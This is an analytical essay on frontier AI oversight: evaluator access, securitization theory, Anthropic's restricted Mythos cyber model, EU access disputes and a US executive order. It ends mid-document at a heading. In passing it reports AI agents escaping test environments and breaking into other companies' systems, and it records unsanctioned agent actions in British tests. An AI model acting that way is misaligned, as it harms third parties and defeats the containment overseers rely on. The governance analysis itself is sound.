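# Who oversees frontier AI: the risks of control by one company or country, and of national security as a reason to keep a technological lead

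## What oversight of an AI model consists of, and how security claims work

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Oversight of such a model consists of five powers: to get information about it, to test it, to publish findings, to decide who may use it, and to stop its release. The company that builds the model starts with all five. Governments and outside researchers have gained a share of some, partly by request and partly by law, and governments increasingly cite national security to justify their share.

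One worry is that if a single company or government held every power, nobody else could catch its mistakes or abuses. Another is that a security reason, once accepted, may outlast the danger that prompted it and come to serve mainly to keep one country's technology ahead. But some of the dangers are real and can justify secrecy and haste, so these worries need to be tested case by case.

### Frontier models and who builds them

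*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by hacking on a catastrophic scale. Because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, it suggests starting with any model that advances the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead considers only relative performance, and counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

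A restriction on "the frontier" never expires by itself if the frontier is defined by rank. There will always be a most capable model, even though a dangerous ability can stop being dangerous once defences catch up with it.

American companies build the strongest models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Microsoft, xAI and Meta also compete. They mostly keep their best models closed, which means customers use them over the internet without receiving the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can copy these open models, and no authority can recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that recent open models from Z.ai and DeepSeek performed about as well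 at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Five powers in different hands

Suppose a company in California finishes a new model. A European regulator demands its technical documents, and a British institute tests it with the company's agreement. A non-profit laboratory that also had early access publishes a critical report. The US Commerce Department forbids the company to serve foreign customers, and the company decides to launch the model in the United States. In this example, a different body holds each of the five powers, and holding one does not give it any of the others. The British institute could not delay the launch even if it had found a serious flaw.

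In practice these powers overlap. Control over access can amount to a power to stop a release, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied an export control (a legal restriction on sending goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or foreign nationals) to Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. Information and testing also depend on each other. A tester who does not know how the developer trained a model, or which safeguards are running, can easily miss one of the model's abilities.

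### The overseers and what they can see

The developer has full access to the weights, the training data, its own test results and the records of use, and needs nobody's permission to examine them. Its weakness as an overseer is that it has a stake in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

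*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written-out reasoning. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect all the internal workings and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. How much time and background information evaluators get also matters. Evaluation periods before release range from zero to more than twenty working days.

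Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or Apollo Research, mostly have limited access to the models they test. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, while a select few get early or privileged access. Individual contracts, which the public rarely sees, set the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Access depends on the developer's consent, so an evaluator that embarrasses a company may be refused access next time.

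Companies have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. Deep access could leak trade secrets or reveal how to get round a model's safeguards, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal precautions can probably deal with most of these problems. They favour structured access, where chosen outsiders can use or test a model under set conditions, without a general release.

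Government testers usually get more access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". A British minister told Parliament in July 2026 that it receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI also has no say over the launch. Soon after the institute was founded, the trade body techUK (2024) pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and does not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

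The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit housed in the standards institute NIST. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This extensive access also comes through voluntary agreements.

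A drawback of relying on consent is that the company, or someone else, can withdraw it. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, and had then changed its mind.

The role of intelligence agencies is the hardest to pin down because outsiders can see so little of what they do. In the United States they take part through CAISI, whose agreements allow testing in classified settings and whose evaluations are open to experts from across government. The agencies have access because the companies consent to it, and secrecy law keeps everyone else from seeing the results. The testers have also been moving closer to security officials. In October 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, became the administration's AI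 coordinator, and the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November CAISI staff were informally reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence.

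Unlike the testers, regulators have a legal right to access. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request information and documents about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. The law is public, so anyone can see what the office may ask for. Yet companies are reluctant to open up to the office because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The EU's code of practice for these models does little to help, because it asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word.

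Companies tend to show more to a body that cannot punish them than to one that can, which has to press harder for access. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants to avoid this trade-off with a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. It is unclear whether compelled access would be as deep as voluntary access, because companies can hand over only what the law requires.

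RUSI observes that a government can order companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily, and that a firm already in trouble with Washington has little leverage to refuse a request.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Governments usually justify claiming powers over a technology by saying that something terrible will happen otherwise. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, builds a theory around such claims. The book, which is the main text of the Copenhagen School of security studies, defines securitization as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside the normal rules.

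Security claims usually come from a person with authority, such as a minister or a general. Each claim concerns something valuable whose survival is supposedly at stake, known in the theory as the referent object. This may be the state, an economy or a way of life. In China, it is social stability and national development, according to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). The three scholars treated the claim as a speech act, a statement that performs an action as well as describing something. Their examples, quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, are promising and naming a ship.

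A security claim is only a "securitizing move" until the relevant audience accepts it. Only then can leaders break normal procedures, according to E-International Relations. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver in which the shared belief in a threat enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

A minister might announce that a new AI model would let a hostile state shut down the power grid. The referent object, or the thing said to be threatened, is then the grid and the country that depends on it. If legislators, the press and the companies accept this claim, the minister can restrict the model by letter that evening, without a bill or a hearing. If they don't, the minister has to publish the evidence, hear objections and seek a majority, as with any other policy.

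Security claims are easy to make about AI. Most people have no direct experience of what a frontier model could do in the wrong hands, and *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that an abstract threat meets little resistance when people have no experience to judge it against. Security agencies can also classify the evidence and decide who takes part in the discussion. The audience that is supposed to approve an exceptional measure may then have to do so without seeing the grounds for it.

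The Copenhagen scholars generally preferred to see issues return to ordinary bargaining and debate, which they called desecuritization. This can happen slowly, as a confrontation settles into something both sides can live with; Cold War détente is the usual example. It can also happen when a political settlement deals with the grievance, when a newer threat draws attention away from the old one, or when officials stop talking about the threat. The last two routes are unsatisfying because the emergency rules may stay in force even when the threat is no longer discussed.

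A standard criticism of the theory is that it focuses too much on dramatic speeches. Scholars of the Paris School hold that security is mostly the product of routine work, in which agencies collect data, write procedures, and build lists and surveillance systems without the public voting on the result or hearing an argument for it. The criticism applies to AI because a testing agreement, a secret threshold or an informal change in who reports to whom can shift power over a model without any speech. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* similarly finds that the theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but not how institutions then act on it.

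The theory does not address whether the threat is real. People can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, and the steps look the same from outside. RUSI, which applies the theory to American controls on frontier models, accepts that these models warrant security attention in some respects. It objects that a narrow group decides who may use them, on terms that others cannot see.

### Protecting against a threat and keeping a lead

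Security claims about AI often contain two distinct aims. A government may want to protect people from a specific threat, such as a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. Or it may want technological dominance, meaning a lead over other countries as a goal in itself. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out both aims for the American testing center, which is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

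The best argument that a technological lead can serve protection is that it gives defenders time. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in software that half the world uses. If the people who maintain the software get the model first, they can repair the flaws before a hostile state has an equally good model. They have that time only while rivals lag behind. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that automated flaw-finding might help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders patched flaws faster than attackers exploited them. A country with a comfortable lead can also delay a launch for more testing more easily than one whose competitor is a week behind.

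This is a serious argument, and anyone who thinks that talk of a lead is always a cover for commercial ambition has to answer it. But it justifies only a limited lead, used for defense. If open models match closed ones at hacking within four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long to prepare, and a restriction that keeps the closed model from them wastes that time. Foreign banks and hospitals run much the same software as American ones, which is one reason European governments wanted access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. A government that wants dominance, by contrast, will never find a lead long enough, because a rival can always catch up later.

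People also conflate the two aims when it suits them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examined what large AI companies told the US government when it was drawing up its AI Action Plan, and found that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon, for example, argued that policies favouring technological dynamism and open markets served national security best. The paper argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. But the same reasoning can just as easily justify heavy regulation of exports, so the wish to stay ahead is little help in judging whether a particular rule is good.

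### Four questions for a security claim

The test for the cases that follow is home-made; it comes from no statute and no school of theory. It consists of four questions:

1. What threat does the government or company name, and on what evidence?
2. Who can check the claim?
3. Does the measure fit the threat?
4. What would end the measure?

"Our adversaries" is a poor answer to the question about the threat because it names a rival but not what the rival would do. Good evidence can be fairly modest. eWeek reported that in July 2026 AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Readers can see what went wrong, how often, and why the figures do not apply directly to ordinary use.

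Security claims are difficult to check when there are good reasons for secrecy. techUK noted that AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can rig the results, and a published list of a model's most dangerous abilities could help people who want to misuse them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from financial auditing, in which independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A security claim is therefore uncheckable only if nobody outside the body making it can examine the evidence. This is a current concern in the United States, where the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

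A security measure may be too broad, shutting out far more people than the danger requires, or too narrow, restricting one company's model while a similar one is free to download. A restriction that made sense in March may also do nothing by October.

An exceptional measure could end on a set date or after a test result, a completed repair or a vote. Someone can check a condition such as "until the maintainers have fixed the flaws". A reason such as "as long as other countries are trying to overtake us" is a standing justification, because in practice it names no circumstances under which the measure would end. A measure can do well on the other three questions and still fail on this one if the threat was real, an inspector confirmed it and the restriction was narrow, but nobody wrote down when it should lapse.

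## Anthropic's Mythos model and Europe's struggle to get access

On 7 April 2026 the San Francisco company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. The company said the model was so good at breaking into software that only a few dozen organisations would get to use it, and only for defence. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for this decision, and no European authority had a clear legal way to challenge it. European officials spent the next five months trying to get their cybersecurity agency a chance to test the model.

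### What Mythos could do

Someone attacking a computer system usually has to find a flaw in the software, known as a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to crash the machine, steal data or take control. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the restricted release, that Mythos could do both better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

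*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers got these results. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and asked Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those it had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy filtered out trivial findings, and hired security professionals checked the most serious ones before anyone contacted the software's maintainers. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

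Mythos had improved most at writing exploits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos produced 181. But the test was easier than a real attack. According to Anthropic's Mythos *System Card* (2026), the researchers left out the sandbox and other defences that protect a real browser, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos still outperformed the older models when the researchers removed those two bugs from the test.

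Outside testers also found a large improvement over earlier models, which Britain's AISI described as a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which suggested it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. AISI could not say with certainty whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* noted.

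In April, outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the secret reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its code and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. This is a good way to make a secret claim checkable later, but until then readers had to trust the company about the number and severity of the flaws.

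By June, public evidence allowed a partial check of Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

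### The case for keeping it back

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was a judgement about timing. The company states in the system card that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks.

Someone who finds a software flaw can exploit it right away. Repairing it takes much longer, because the maintainer has to confirm the report, then write and release a fix, which every user has to install. If Anthropic had put Mythos on sale in April, attackers could have used it to look for thousands of unrepaired flaws while maintainers were still reading the first reports. With about fifty known users, all bound to defensive work, the company had few accounts to monitor for misuse. Each additional user might misuse the model or let a password leak.

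Releasing the model to everyone and training it to refuse dangerous requests would be difficult, because a program's maintainer and an attacker can ask for its flaws in the same words. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It monitored suspicious requests from its chosen partners but did not block them, because blocking would have interfered with the partners' work. The main protection was therefore vetting the users.

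Anthropic also expected the restriction to stop being useful fairly soon, because many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. Carlini and colleagues compare the arrival of these models with that of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a routine part of defence. The researchers expect AI to benefit defenders more than attackers as well, after a dangerous transition.

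This is a strong argument for a delay. It names a threat, offers evidence for it and ties the restriction to a head start that will run out. Epoch AI's results even strengthen it somewhat, because Mythos had its clearest advantage in writing exploits, and attackers need those more than defenders do. (Defenders do get something out of them, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.)

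The argument is weaker on when the restriction should end. On 2 June Anthropic said that nobody had adequate safeguards for a general release. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a version of the new Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The company may have made quick progress, or it may have accepted a lower standard. The 2 June announcement included no measure of "highly robust" that outsiders could use to tell which.

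In its April announcement, Anthropic also made a much broader claim, that the new hacking abilities were another reason why America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic did not say how long this lead should last, and the case for a head start of a few months does not support an open-ended one.

### Who got in, and who chose them

Anthropic called its programme for the chosen users Project Glasswing. The twelve founding members included Anthropic, and most of the others were large American technology companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation were also founding members. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

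On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It again declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The countries included France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

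Anthropic chose the new members by how much harm a successful attack on their software would do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration scarce access, but it favours big suppliers. An attack on one regional hospital or mid-sized bank would never affect 100 million people, although attacks on several thousand of them together might. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, raised this objection early. A head start for defenders is only useful if it reaches those who could not already afford it, and the first places went to companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

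In October Anthropic moved towards an ordinary application process. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access.

Anthropic's board of directors could overrule these choices. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect most of the directors.

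This arrangement can protect a decision like the one on Mythos, because shareholders who want the model sold cannot choose most of the board. But it gives no vote to those the decision shuts out, such as a German bank or the German government, though they can ask Anthropic again.

The American government was in a better position. Anthropic made the first decision about access alone, but Washington soon had a say in later ones. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by May Washington had opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, and Anthropic said it had worked closely with US officials before the June expansion.

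### Five months of talks

About a week after the announcement, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said it was in talks with the company. The talks gave the agency some insight into how Mythos worked, but it had not been able to test the model, The Decoder reported. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, thought it urgent to know whether tools this powerful would reach the open market.

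The Decoder largely blamed Europe's own weaknesses for its exclusion. The EU had no testing body as capable as the British one, and its AI Office, which had more than 125 staff, struggled to hire specialists on EU pay scales. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, thought Anthropic might want the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible. From that point of view, the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

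On 6 May a committee of the European Parliament held a hearing on the risks of Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation had arrived at short notice. The head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told the members that her office had talked to the company but had not been given access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The following week, OpenAI executive George Osborne, a former British finance minister, offered the European Commission access to a model that, like Mythos, could find and exploit flaws. OpenAI was soon sharing the model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times. The offer was good publicity for OpenAI, but it also meant that Anthropic alone could not decide whether Europe got an advanced hacking model. OpenAI's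 substitute was weaker, though, as Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven months for Mythos.

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. ENISA did not yet have access, although several accounts that summer counted it as a user from then on. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access and that the EU first had to set up its own safeguards.

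On 12 June, the American export control forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Washington lifted it at the end of June, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 at first, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency also had OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Anthropic allowed only defensive use and did not give ENISA the newer Mythos 5.1. The terms of October's new programme should give the agency a way to get Mythos 5.1, if they apply to it as they do to other Glasswing members.

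### What exclusion cost

Much of Glasswing's benefit reaches people outside it. When a member repairs a flaw in Linux or a web browser, European hospitals get the repair along with everyone else. But no American partner will search for flaws in systems that only an excluded organisation has, such as a bank's in-house payment software or a utility's network setup.

European banks were especially worried. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that many run old software and depend on each other, so one failure can set off others. The largest American banks already had access to Mythos. Repairs also create a danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn known flaws that were not yet widely repaired into working exploits. Once attackers have a comparable model, the fixes that make Glasswing's members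 safer will therefore make organisations that install them slowly easier targets.

How much the lack of access harmed Europe is uncertain. Timmers and the European politicians described a risk but did not point to a break-in that access would have prevented. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's hearing that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. He expected a few years of pain but no "doomsday". In the curl case, Mythos found little in software that people had already examined with older tools, which also suggests that the harm was limited.

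Anthropic's argument about fewer users justifies withholding a general release despite these drawbacks, at least during the months when most of the flaws remained open. It is a much weaker reason to exclude ENISA or the BSI. One more public agency with a defensive job adds little risk to a programme with 200 members, and it can pass on what it learns to thousands of organisations that would never qualify themselves. Leaks are a reasonable worry, and some of the delay came from Europe's need to prepare a secure setup. But that is a reason to help an agency meet the conditions quickly, and Anthropic did not make an offer until seven weeks after its announcement.

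### What European law could compel

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to order a company to provide information, allow its models to be evaluated and reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

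None of this was much use in April, because enforcement was still four months away and Mythos was not on sale in Europe. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the act, said that the EU was on the sidelines for that reason. The act might still have applied, however. The Decoder pointed out that under the Commission's guidelines, even internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. Anthropic's position also became harder to defend once organisations in France and Germany joined Glasswing, because the act treats supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business as making it available, whether or not the customer pays. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that companies still dispute whether the rules apply before a launch.

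Even at full strength, these powers would not have given Europe everything it wanted. The Commission can require access to a model to check whether a company manages its risks properly, but it cannot order the company to let a Dutch bank use the model to scan the bank's own software. The harshest penalty, removing a model from the market, would not deter a company that is already keeping the model off the market. Fines are a more credible threat, since Anthropic sells other models in Europe.

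Article 2(3) of the act also exempts AI systems that public bodies or private companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A spy agency that uses Mythos only for national security is outside the act, but Glasswing's power companies and hospitals are not, so the act still covers the model's civilian use. A company that gave its strongest model only to security agencies could argue that the act did not apply. European governments wanted this exclusion for their own agencies, and it lets them use AI in ways the Commission cannot inspect, much like the arrangement they object to in Washington.

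The first serious test of the new powers concerns the companies' conduct rather than access to Mythos. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems. By October the AI Office was looking into both companies, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the rules' first enforcement test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the act covers such testing, because it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could begin that month.

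The outcome directly affects cases like Mythos. If the Commission can act only after a launch, a company can avoid the Commission's oversight of its most dangerous model by not launching it, even while its employees and chosen partners use it every day.

### The Commission's plan

On 7 July, a week after the export control ended, the European Commission responded with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission accepted that safety concerns may justify restricting a model. But it objected that companies often do not make clear which organisations qualify or how they choose them, and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who in Europe gets access.

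The main remedy is a European Blueprint for structured access, which the Commission and ENISA were to write by the end of 2026. It is guidance for companies on how to give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It is to set criteria for different kinds of users, such as national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers, and security conditions they must meet. Companies would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations given access would share what they learned. The blueprint creates no new obligations, so companies can ignore it.

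The Commission also said the blueprint should set out what the EU will do if "a provider or a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws a model, a scenario that events in June had made plausible. It did not specify these measures in July, though it said it would explore joint purchasing to get timely access to models for general use.

Other parts of the plan deal with Europe's lack of expertise. The Commission will fund a European body to evaluate models, but not until 2027. The body would support the AI Office's oversight and would have to cover cybersecurity. To help defenders, ENISA and the Commission's research centre were to open a secure platform by the end of 2026 where operators can try out AI tools on simulated networks.

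The plan then argues that Europe should build its own frontier models because they matter for defence and the whole economy as well as for hacking. The Commission argued that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Building them would take hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private money. The Commission thought that not building them might cost even more, and that this cost would grow every year as the gap widened. By comparison, the EU is spending about €200 million on AI for cybersecurity under its current long-term budget.

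Bertuzzi found little in the plan beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate with American companies. That is a fair assessment on access, although published criteria would at least let a rejected applicant argue that it met them.

### Sovereignty and its missing end point

"Sovereignty" in this debate means being able to use and defend important technology without another country's permission. The security argument for it starts out well because anyone can check the evidence without a security clearance. The threat is that a foreign company or government will cut off a tool that European defenders depend on, and this happened in June.

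Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors in Brussels, think that Europe cannot catch up by building its own frontier models, because the best models help to build their successors and the necessary chips are scarce. They would rather ensure that cutting Europe off would harm both sides. Europe would seek guaranteed access, models that run on computers in Europe, joint safety tests and emergency rules that do not suddenly exclude allies. In return, it could offer things that America needs, such as the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds for making advanced chips. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* likewise calls full technological sovereignty unachievable and proposes a transatlantic forum to settle disputes over export controls before they escalate.

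Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, reply that mutual dependence is an illusion when one side can retaliate only by hurting itself. They see the fallback in the Commission's plan as an admission that Europe is already at Washington's mercy. They accept the blueprint as a supplement, but want Europe to have enough capability of its own to bear being cut off.

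They have a point about bargaining power, since withholding chipmaking machines would work too slowly to help a hospital that lost its security tools overnight. But Europe could withstand a cut-off without having the best model in the world. The Commission wrote that models already available, including open ones, can strengthen Europe's defences, and that the greater difficulty is getting repairs installed. An open model on European computers may be some months behind the frontier, but no foreign government can switch it off. The plan includes an effort to let defenders run available models on the EU's own computing centres. This fits the threat much better than spending hundreds of billions on a race to build the best model.

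The race also has no defined end, because the Commission did not say how capable a European model would have to be before the emergency was over. If the reason for building is that the gap grows every year, that reason gets stronger each time Europe falls further behind. The Commission also wrote of "competitive advantage" and of making the EU "a leading AI continent". These are aims of industrial policy and have little to do with whether someone in Washington can switch off a hospital's tools.

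Sevenard and Cook write that Europe should at least be able to get through another restriction like the one in June without its industry, defence and research stopping. The EU could test this with an exercise in which power companies, banks and hospitals do without American models for a month, and count how many can still find and repair their own security flaws. Once nearly all of them could, security would no longer justify further spending, and supporters of a European frontier model would have to argue for it on economic grounds.

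## The US government takes control of model releases

President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models ten days before the June 2026 cut-off that alarmed Europe. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline and then let them return, and OpenAI was offering its newest model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Officials relied on a 2018 export statute and on requests that the companies knew could be risky to refuse.

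### The order of 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance".

Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Federal agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their search for software flaws and distribute fixes. These measures partly address the complaint that Project Glasswing gave a head start to firms that could already protect themselves.

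Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to work out a procedure for new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models the procedure covers. Its director judges a model's hacking abilities by classified benchmarks, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together, get early access to the model, mainly to secure critical infrastructure.

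Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so the procedure would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into software.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as news reports often suggested. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the developer and the government could keep a model limited to those partners indefinitely. The order does not define a trusted partner or give any criteria for choosing one.

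A developer may decline to hand over a model early, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that nobody can opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves intact every power that the law already gives a government department, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

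### Three days after launch

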